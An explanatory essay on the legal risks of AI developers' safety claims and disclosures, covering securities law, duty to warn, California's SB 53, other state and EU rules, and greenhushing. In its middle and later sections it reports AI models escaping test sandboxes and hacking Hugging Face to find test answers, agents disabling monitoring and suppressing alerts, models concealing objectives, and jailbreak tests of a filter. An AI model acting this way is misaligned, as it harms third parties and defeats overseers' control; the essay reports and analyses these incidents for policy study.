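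Federal law protects many forecasts by public companies if meaningful warnings accompany them, but it excludes forecasts made in initial public offerings. Courts can still find that clear warnings kept such a forecast from misleading anyone, so a company has good reason to write long risk factors, the section that lists what could go wrong.

Anthropic's risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's offering, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). They would take almost five hours to read. Anthropic wrote that people "both within our organization" and outside it were concerned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not build and run it with appropriate safeguards. It warned that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research,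 including safety research, so a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) could undermine that work. It added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result."

Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing that its safeguards "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The words "have been" matter legally because the Ninth Circuit has allowed investors to sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing data problems as things that could happen when, the investors alleged, they already had. Anthropic's sentence avoids that mistake, though it doesn't specify how often the safeguards failed or how badly.

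Two critics thought the filing said too little, for different reasons. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company said little about risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus addressed to the public. The complaint is fair, but it is about securities law, which requires a company to explain what could hurt its shareholders. For example, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, but presents this as a risk to its business.

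Mowshowitz (2026) thought in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was playing down the danger, because the filing mentioned existential risk briefly and in the passive voice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. An investor who read only that "concerns have been raised" would not guess this, so that wording might be a half-truth under *Omnicare*. Anthropic could answer that the filing attributes some of the concern to people inside the company, and that Amodei has stated his estimate publicly. The second answer is fairly strong, because an investor who knew the omitted fact when buying cannot recover under Section 11.

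Mowshowitz also questioned the company's safety structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, but on his reading the founders and employees together can overrule it. If so, the trust is a weaker safeguard than its name suggests. But the company disclosed the arrangement, and promised on the cover only that the trust would "help ensure" responsible management.

Anthropic revised its registration statement before the sale. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, repeated the line about its commitment to AI safety, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noted new text on AI safety. Section 11 applies to the version in force when the registration took effect, so a plaintiff would compare any later disclosure with that text, not the October draft.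 The cover also carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor checked the prospectus for accuracy, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. An AI company therefore can't advertise its SEC registration as official confirmation of its safety statements.

The risk factors protect Anthropic much better against investors than against customers. An investor who sues must contend with everything in the registration statement, whether or not she read it. A parent or small business owner who sees "safety at the frontier" on a web page has no reason to open a 300-page securities filing, and the FTC does not expect people to look elsewhere for the limits of a claim. The filing could also help a state that sued Anthropic over its advertising, much as Florida is using OpenAI's report on GPT-4 against OpenAI. The filing's statement that "such safeguards are incomplete" is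 a plainer admission than anything Florida quotes from that report.

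## What AI developers must disclose about risk

Anthropic published its long list of risks because it was selling shares, and securities law penalizes companies whose registration statements omit required facts. A company that isn't selling shares can often withhold what it knows about its product's dangers, because US law imposes no general duty to disclose them. Withholding that information is unlawful mainly when the company has already told part of the truth, sells a product it knows can injure people, or is covered by a statute that requires disclosure.

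### Half-truths and pure omissions

Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation owned a business that stored fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the high-sulfur oil was declining, and its share price fell 41%.

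In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), the main federal rule against securities fraud. A pure omission is silence that doesn't make any of the company's statements misleading. The SEC requires listed companies to disclose known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their income, and Moab, an investor, had argued that a company commits fraud by leaving one out. The rule covers false statements and omissions that make "statements made" misleading, so an investor has to identify something the company stated that the missing fact would have corrected.

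A developer tells a half-truth if it reports that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests but omits that a well-known trick usually gets past the model's safeguards. A developer with a worse product can avoid telling a half-truth by publishing no test results, so the rule is harder on the more open company.

The loophole is limited. The agency can still act against a company that breaks SEC disclosure rules, and Section 11 still covers registration statements. AI developers also talk about safety so often that an investor will usually find a statement to sue over.

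The FTC draws a similar line, as it did in its 1984 decision on International Harvester's gasoline tractors. The tractors could spray hot fuel when someone loosened the cap, and the company had known this for years without effectively warning owners. The Commission decided that this silence was not deceptive but was unfair, because it led to serious injuries that owners could not reasonably have avoided.

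### The duty to warn

Unlike a warranty claim, a failure-to-warn claim does not depend on what the seller promised. Sellers generally have to warn of dangers that they know or should know about and that users would not recognize for themselves. Florida and Adam Raine's parents are each suing OpenAI partly on this theory.

In many states the duty to warn continues after the sale. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the Michigan Supreme Court considered Buicks with defective power brakes. General Motors had told its dealers to repair the brakes when owners brought the cars in, but had not told the owners. A mechanic who forgot that one of these cars had no brakes drove it into a colleague, who lost a leg. The court held that General Motors should have warned the owners as soon as it learned of the defect.

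The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* sets out when a reasonable seller would send such a warning:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk
- it can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know about the danger
- it can reach them, and they can act on the warning
- the risk is serious enough to justify the cost

A chatbot developer would struggle to argue that warning its users was impractical. It can show every user a message within hours and at almost no cost, while a carmaker in the 1950s had to trace owners by mail.

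Where a warning appears also matters. OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards are weaker in long conversations. A teenager three hours into a conversation is unlikely to have read that post, and the notice under the message box does not mention the problem. A warning shown during long conversations would be much better.

The injured person usually has to show that a warning would have changed what happened. Some states presume that people heed warnings, but a developer could argue that a user in a crisis would have ignored one. That argument is weaker if the warning would have gone to a parent.

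Failure-to-warn law does not fit every harm that AI causes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which was not a user who needed instructions for the product. The harm was a security breach, while product liability law mainly compensates physical injury. For risks like these, the duty to disclose has to come from a statute.

### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces its text as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

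The law is about "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

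A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. The law lists the topics it must cover, such as the use of outside evaluators and the security of unreleased models, but lets the developer choose its own thresholds. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change, so a weaker policy could apply for a month before the public learns of it.

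Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. For smaller developers, the report covers basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical report that many developers already publish with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains this information.

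Some of the most useful information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks of using their own models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office will publish an anonymized annual summary starting in 2027.

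### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. The law exempts statements that the developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances.

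The exception has two conditions, so sincerity alone isn't enough. But the exception protects companies much better than the rule in the Talwin case, where the drugmaker was liable even though it could not have foreseen the patient's reaction. Under SB 53's standard, the drugmaker would probably have won.

The ban covers only catastrophic risk, so "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" falls outside it, even if the sentence is misleading. The ban is not limited to advertising, so an executive's testimony to a legislature about catastrophic risk could fall within it, which would raise the First Amendment questions from the Nike case. Developers might also challenge the duty to publish. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and similar content. A duty to report on a company's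 own safety tests should be easier to defend, because those reports are more factual.

A large developer that violates its own framework, misses a required report or makes a forbidden statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, lawmakers added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that made a false statement about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing this fine.

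### The hack that California did not need to hear about

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack voluntarily. SB 53 did not require it to report the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with their safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting their test environment to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the test answers.

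The law defines a critical safety incident as any of four situations. Three involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, none of which happened here. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

KQED treats that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test, which is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. But the state would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and increased the risk of a catastrophe. The state might have a stronger case over OpenAI's discovery, reported in October, that agents it was using internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

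In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, so that developers would have to monitor them for break-ins to other companies' systems (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). OpenAI supported the bill only after the governor signed it. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act on it.

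### Complaints and enforcement

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that, under the framework, this rating required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

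OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the model's safety report. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. It is therefore harder to prove that a developer broke a vague policy. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, summed up the law's requirements as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

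The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing state law. It opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, while also monitoring compliance across the industry (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Public reporting through early December shows no penalty under SB 53.

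California sued OpenAI on November 16, citing its unfair competition and public nuisance laws on the title page instead of SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring, but missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the hack. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

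Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

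The choice of law makes sense because the unfair competition law requires the state to show only that a statement was likely to mislead the public. The state does not have to connect the statement to a risk of 50 deaths, and good faith is no defense. The penalty is much smaller, at up to $2,500 per violation, but the state can seek it for each of many violations. Private groups can also use this law, within limits, as the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies did four days earlier.

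### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. New York's legislature copied much of California's approach, and the RAISE Act's statement of purpose, as published by the New York State Senate, repeats a finding from California's SB 53 almost word for word. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes the reporting rules, and the security company Resecurity summarizes the Illinois law.

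| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers; framework duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers |
| What they disclose | Safety framework, a report with each new model, critical safety incidents, risks from internal use | Safety framework and critical safety incidents | Safety practices, a catastrophic risk plan updated each year, significant incidents; independent audits each year from 2028 |
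| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation |

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. A developer that discovered an incident on a Monday morning would have to report it by Thursday morning, so the first report will often be incomplete. California gives developers two weeks, which allows more time to investigate, and lets them amend their reports, but two weeks is a long time if the same model is still running elsewhere. Neither deadline applies to an incident that falls outside the law's definition.

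The Illinois audits could do more than the shorter deadline. California mostly relies on the developer's own account of whether it follows its framework, while an Illinois auditor will have to check. The audits will be mandatory for large developers, unlike TRUSTe's privacy seal, which was voluntary and benefited dubious websites most. The auditor may still hesitate to criticize a company that pays its fees.

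### The federal notification mandate

In early October 2026, Anthropic told the federal government that during testing, one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them. Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said on October 9 that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. It called this "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

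The statement's legal force is doubtful. It cites no statute or regulation, sets no deadline or penalty, and does not define an incident. It mentions a memorandum of understanding that President Trump had secured with the leading US developers. Such a memorandum binds a company only if the company signed it and its terms create a contract. Presidents generally need authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose duties on private businesses, and citing national security does not supply that authority.

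A company would still be unwise to ignore the mandate. The government can stop buying from a company that displeases it, and the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the task force. If a company publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception, as it did with Gateway Learning's privacy policy.

SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own incident reporting rules, even if the standard appears only in a guidance document. But the standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, and a press statement without a deadline is unlikely to qualify.

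### Product liability and documentation in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. US courts have not settled whether software is a product. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes medically recognized psychological harm, which matters for chatbots.

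A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, a court considers how the company presented the product, its foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning, and the needs of the group it was designed for. A company that advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers therefore raises the standard the chatbot must meet. An injured person does not need to have seen the advertisement, though a buyer suing on a warranty often does.

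Warnings do not lower the standard to the same degree. According to the directive's preamble, they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also cannot exclude its liability in its terms of service.

The directive also makes it harder for companies to benefit from withholding information. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

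Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers that release general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators. They must also tell businesses that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. The public gets only a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

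OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that turns "undue delay" into specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. That category seems to fit the Hugging Face hack better than anything in SB 53, although one of the models involved was unreleased. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for giving it misleading information.

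### When a safety report becomes a claim

A single system card can serve as SB 53's transparency report, supply part of the documentation that the AI Act requires, and be evidence that the developer warned people, at least those who could be expected to read it. That group probably includes a hospital's software team, but it does not include a 15-year-old user.

The developer can also be liable for factual statements in the same document. A false statement about catastrophic risk could violate SB 53. The FTC could ask what evidence supported a claim in the report, and investors could sue if the claim misled them, as they could over SolarWinds' Security Statement. The developer can't defend a false statement on the grounds that the law required a report, because the developer chose the wording.

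A developer that says "outside experts tested the model before release" would be telling a half-truth if the experts had two days and could test only a version with its safeguards switched on. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to summarize the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the removals as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

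A detailed report also creates evidence against its publisher in other cases, as OpenAI's report on GPT-4 has in Florida. In Europe, a manufacturer can sometimes escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which would be nearly impossible if a report had described the danger. These risks give developers a reason to publish little, but a developer that never disclosed a danger can't argue that it warned anyone.

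A long safety report may not show that the company understands its own model. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that time pressure and AI-generated documents have made a polished safety document weaker evidence that people understand the AI system. They propose that whoever decides to deploy a system should write down what they do and don't understand about it, for others to test. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company but have not yet tested it with real decision-makers.

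Such a statement could have legal value in California. An executive who approves an AI-written report without understanding it may honestly believe every sentence, which would satisfy the good-faith half of SB 53's exception. The company would still have to show that it was reasonable to publish claims that nobody there could explain.

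## Common AI safety statements tested against these rules

Most public safety statements by AI developers are much shorter than a system card. The table below lists seven typical ones, and developers have published something close to each.

OpenAI used the exact phrase "Built with safety in mind", and its claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" comes close to "our model is safe". In November 2025 Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.5 "the most robustly aligned model we have released to date", a more technical version of "our safest model yet". Earlier that year it reported that a new filter had blocked over 95% of attempts to get around its model's safeguards. Anthropic's founders told investors that the company was "a deeply values-driven organization", founded largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors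 include possible harms from runaway AI*).

The statement closest to a promise about release came from OpenAI, after Florida asked a court to restrict its work on new models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until they had additional safeguards.

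Anthropic makes the most detailed version of the "independently tested" claim. In October 2026 it announced that it had given staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its offices, hardware and internal tools. METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions in predefined categories, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, points out that Anthropic still decides what falls into the categories.

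The table assumes that each statement appears on a page for customers. The figures in the last column are invented.

| Statement | Likely treatment | Evidence it needs | Who could sue | A version that is true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our model is safe" | Fact, if the page also describes tests or names a group of users; otherwise possibly puffery | Proof for every use that customers would assume, which no developer has | FTC, states, buyers, rivals | "Doctors reviewed 5,000 of Model X's answers about common medicines and found 12 that could have caused serious harm." |
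| "Our safest model yet" | Fact, because it makes a comparison | The same tests on the old and new models, for each harm customers would have in mind | FTC, states, customers who paid to upgrade | "Model X gave harmful advice in 2% of our self-harm tests, against 5% for Model W. It did slightly worse on medical questions." |
| "Built with safety in mind" | Puffery alone; possibly an implied claim about the product if the page lists protections | Records showing that safety work changed the design | States, as Florida has; FTC | "Parents can block the chatbot at night. They can't read their teenager's conversations." |
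| "Blocked 99% of harmful requests in our tests" | Fact, and a half-truth if it leaves out important conditions | The list of requests, who wrote them, and results against people who keep trying | FTC, states, business customers, investors | "Model X refused 99% of 5,000 single requests that our staff wrote. Two of our 50 outside testers got past its safeguards within a day." |
| "We are a safety company" | Mostly opinion | Figures on staff and spending | Investors; FTC, if customers take it as a claim about the product | "Last year 18% of our researchers worked mainly on safety." |
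| "We will not release a model we have not shown to be safe" | Promise, and a statement about current policy | Proof that managers meant it, and test results for each release | Customers with a contract that includes it; FTC; states; investors | "We test every model for help with biological weapons and hold back any that scores above 20. We will give 60 days' notice before changing this rule." |
| "Independently tested" | Fact | The tester's name, access, time, payment and freedom to publish | FTC, states, business customers, investors | "Evaluator Z tested Model X for six weeks. We paid its costs and could not stop it from publishing." |

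Competitors could challenge most of the factual claims too. Foley's *“Green” Greenwashing* describes a maker of hearing protection that sued a rival over "unqualified" claims about its earplugs.

### A 99% success rate

"Blocked 99% of harmful requests in our tests" is hard to judge because it includes a qualification and may be accurate. The legal risk is that customers will take it as a prediction of how the model will behave in use, much as smokers relied on tar ratings.

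The score depends on how the developer chose the requests. Suppose 950 of a test's 1,000 requests are so crude that any recent model would refuse them. A model that refuses all 950 and 40 of the 50 difficult ones scores 99%, even though it fails on a fifth of the difficult requests, which are the only ones that are informative to customers.

A test of single requests also doesn't measure what happens when someone keeps trying. If every new wording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 69 wordings would have a 50% chance of success, and someone who tried 300 would have a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests may fail however they are worded. But once somebody finds a trick and posts it online, other people can succeed on their first attempt.

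The results for Anthropic's filter depended heavily on how it was tested. The company first ran 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get past the model's safeguards, and 86% succeeded without the filter, compared with 4.4% with it. Anthropic then invited the public to try to get answers to eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels within days. Anthropic published both results and also reported that the filter slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. That is a well-qualified claim, but a sales page that said only that the filter blocked 95% of attempts would have misled a company worried about determined attackers.

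Even a claim limited to "in our tests" is a statement of fact that a developer can get wrong. During some of Anthropic's security evaluations in 2026, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The test machines were connected to the internet, and Claude models used the connection to break into real organizations' systems. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. If a developer advertised results from a "sealed environment" like that one, its honest belief would not be a defense to an FTC deception case. The agency would also ask whether anyone had checked that the environment was sealed before the company made the claim.

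### A promise about release

"We will not release a model we have not shown to be safe" may be the riskiest of the seven statements to publish, even though it sounds the most responsible. A customer who has read it will reasonably take each new release to mean that the company has shown the model to be safe. Each launch then implies an absolute safety claim, even if the launch page never uses the word "safe". No developer could support that claim for a general-purpose chatbot, since even 10,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000.

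The company could reply that "shown to be safe" means the model passed the company's own tests. That would make the promise much weaker than it sounds, because the company chooses the tests and can rewrite them. Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause training was more specific, and Anthropic still dropped it.

OpenAI's pledge about training has a similar weakness. A single new safeguard might count as "additional", and the company can decide which of its models are the "most capable". A court might also treat a spokesperson's answer to reporters about a lawsuit as protected speech rather than advertising. Florida could ask the judge to write the pledge into an order. The two sides would then have to define the safeguards, and the state would have a way to enforce them.

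Canada's competition regulator advises businesses that make claims about future environmental performance to know what they must do to achieve the claim, have a concrete and verifiable plan with interim targets, and have already taken meaningful steps (Kuzma and Rudge, 2026, *Further amendments to the environmental claims provisions of the Competition Act*). An AI developer could apply this advice to a safety promise by naming the test, the score that stops a release and the person who decides. It should also give notice before any change, so that customers who relied on the promise have time to leave. SB 53 requires less, because it lets a developer announce a change to its safety framework after making it.

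### The case for saying nothing

A cautious lawyer might advise a client not to publish any of the rewritten statements in the table, because almost all of them contain a checkable figure or detail and several admit a failure. A vague slogan carries less legal risk, and publishing nothing carries the least. If the law punishes companies for what they publish about safety, they may publish less, and the public may know less about the risks.

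Companies can have good reason to drop even claims they could defend. *Kattwalk and Kattison Avenue* (2026), a magazine from the law firm Katten, explains that a company may stay silent when defending a claim would cost more than the claim brings in. In environmental advertising, this is called "greenhushing".

Canada provides the best evidence. In June 2024 Parliament required companies to back up environmental claims about their business with "adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology", but did not define the phrase. Days before the law took effect, Pathways Alliance, a coalition of the country's six largest oil sands producers, removed all claims about its environmental and climate performance from its website. Conor Chell of KPMG Law said the vast majority of companies had removed or significantly revised their disclosures, according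 to National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing*.

The government came to agree that the law had backfired. Its 2025 budget stated that the rules were "having the opposite of the desired effect", CKOM reported, and a government spokesperson told The Narwhal that companies were withholding information that could help attract green investment. Parliament narrowed the law in March 2026. Companies had withheld information even though, as of that April, nobody had brought a case over an environmental claim to the Competition Tribunal under the deceptive marketing rules, according to Kuzma and Rudge.

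The American numbers are larger but harder to interpret. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the Year of Greenhushing* (2025) describes a survey of 75 firms in which 85% had kept or expanded their sustainability programs but only 16% had publicly reaffirmed them. Mentions of sustainability terms in large US companies' earnings calls fell 76% in three years. Target cut its mentions of "sustainability" from 62 in 2024 to zero in 2025, according to Cole, Sady and Unis (2026), in *Environmental Claims*. But companies also feared the Trump administration and Republican attorneys general, so these figures can't show how much of the silence came from false advertising law. One company refused to let Trellis write about its electric vehicles because it didn't want to become a political target.

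Companies may also blame the law for decisions they made for other reasons. Royal Bank of Canada cited the new rules when it dropped a commitment to facilitate $500 billion in sustainable finance. Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told National Magazine that the rules were an excuse, and speculated that the returns had disappointed the bank. Kondratjeva and Vitins (2024) found that companies that engaged in greenwashing told investors less after the EU proposed a law on green claims, but found no such link in what companies told consumers.

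It is also a success when companies drop vague or unverified claims. Julien Beaulieu, a Quebec lawyer who studies corporate climate responsibility, welcomed fewer claims if the remaining ones were precise and verified. If OpenAI deleted "safe by default" from its posts, parents would lose no useful information.

Losing published test results and incident reports would be much worse. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only after a competitor disclosed an incident, prompting it to search its old transcripts. If the competitor's lawyers had advised against disclosing the incident, Anthropic might have taken longer to find the break-ins.

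### Warnings used as evidence

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on November 12, 2026 gives AI companies a new reason to keep quiet. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and two other advocacy groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance and want a court order barring them from developing more advanced models.

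Much of the introduction to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. The groups quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. They also cite the warning about insurers in the amended share registration that Anthropic filed two days earlier. In that filing, Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti noted.

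Florida accuses OpenAI of giving false assurances. The advocacy groups instead argue that the companies' warnings are right and cite them as evidence that the companies knew of the danger and carried on. Qualifying every safety claim would not have protected the companies from this argument, which they could have avoided only by keeping quiet about the danger.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, write, "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation." Product liability often depends on whether a company could foresee a harm, and punitive damages often depend on whether it knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. They expect companies' top lawyers to push executives to tone down their warnings.

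The lawsuit may well fail. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asked in September whether anyone could sue to stop AI development before a disaster, and lawyers urged caution. The groups have to show that they lost money or property, and a judge may be reluctant to halt an industry's research based on predictions. But even a failed lawsuit costs money to defend, so it could still make executives more careful about what they say.

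Silence would not protect a company completely, because a court can order it to hand over internal documents. The cigarette companies kept their research private for decades, and it became some of the strongest evidence against them. A company that warned people openly can also argue that it took the danger seriously and tried to reduce it, as VandeHei and Allen acknowledge. That argument is convincing only if the warnings changed what the company did, so an executive who predicts a 25% chance of disaster and keeps building at the same speed will get little benefit from having been frank.

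### Mandatory disclosure and good-faith exceptions

If every large developer has to publish its test results, an honest company is no worse off than a secretive one. Penalties for false claims alone can't achieve this. A 2011 study by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, cited in *The Price of Greenwashing* (2026), found that the threat of an audit can push companies to disclose selectively. An AI developer in that position would publish its good results and leave out the bad ones.

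State laws such as SB 53 already require some disclosure, but mostly about catastrophic risk. A developer can comply without publishing anything about how its chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers. Delaware also requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, but Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. He wants a public risk statement to include who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

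A good-faith exception like the one in SB 53 reduces the legal risk of honest mistakes. It should be narrower for advertising than for test results and incident reports, because a company can easily withdraw a slogan it can't support. Damage to a company's reputation may not deter lying enough to replace legal liability. *The Price of Greenwashing* also cites a 2005 study of companies that broke environmental rules, which found that they lost market value almost entirely because of legal penalties, not damage to their reputations.

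Aviation has a more precise form of protection. US federal law bars lawyers from using a National Transportation Safety Board crash report in a civil suit for damages, but they can use the factual records its investigators collect. A similar rule for AI could encourage developers to explain what went wrong in an incident by protecting their published analysis, while leaving the underlying logs available to victims.

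Canada's 2026 amendments also suggest a way to reduce companies' silence while still requiring evidence. Parliament removed the undefined "internationally recognized methodology" requirement and stopped private parties from bringing cases under the rule on claims about a business, but companies still need adequate and proper substantiation. Uncertainty could be an even bigger problem for AI, because experts have not agreed on how to measure a chatbot's safety. A regulator could help by publishing examples of evidence it would accept, as the FTC does for environmental claims in its Green Guides.

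### Claims with conditions of use

Other safety-critical industries have a method for describing a component's safety when its maker doesn't know where customers will use it. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, a chip supplier can develop a "safety element out of context". The supplier lists its assumptions about the car in a safety manual, and the carmaker has to check that they hold in its design. For example, the supplier might assume that the chip will stay below a certain temperature and that another component will catch certain errors. Suppliers of railway signaling equipment similarly hand over a list of safety-related application conditions.

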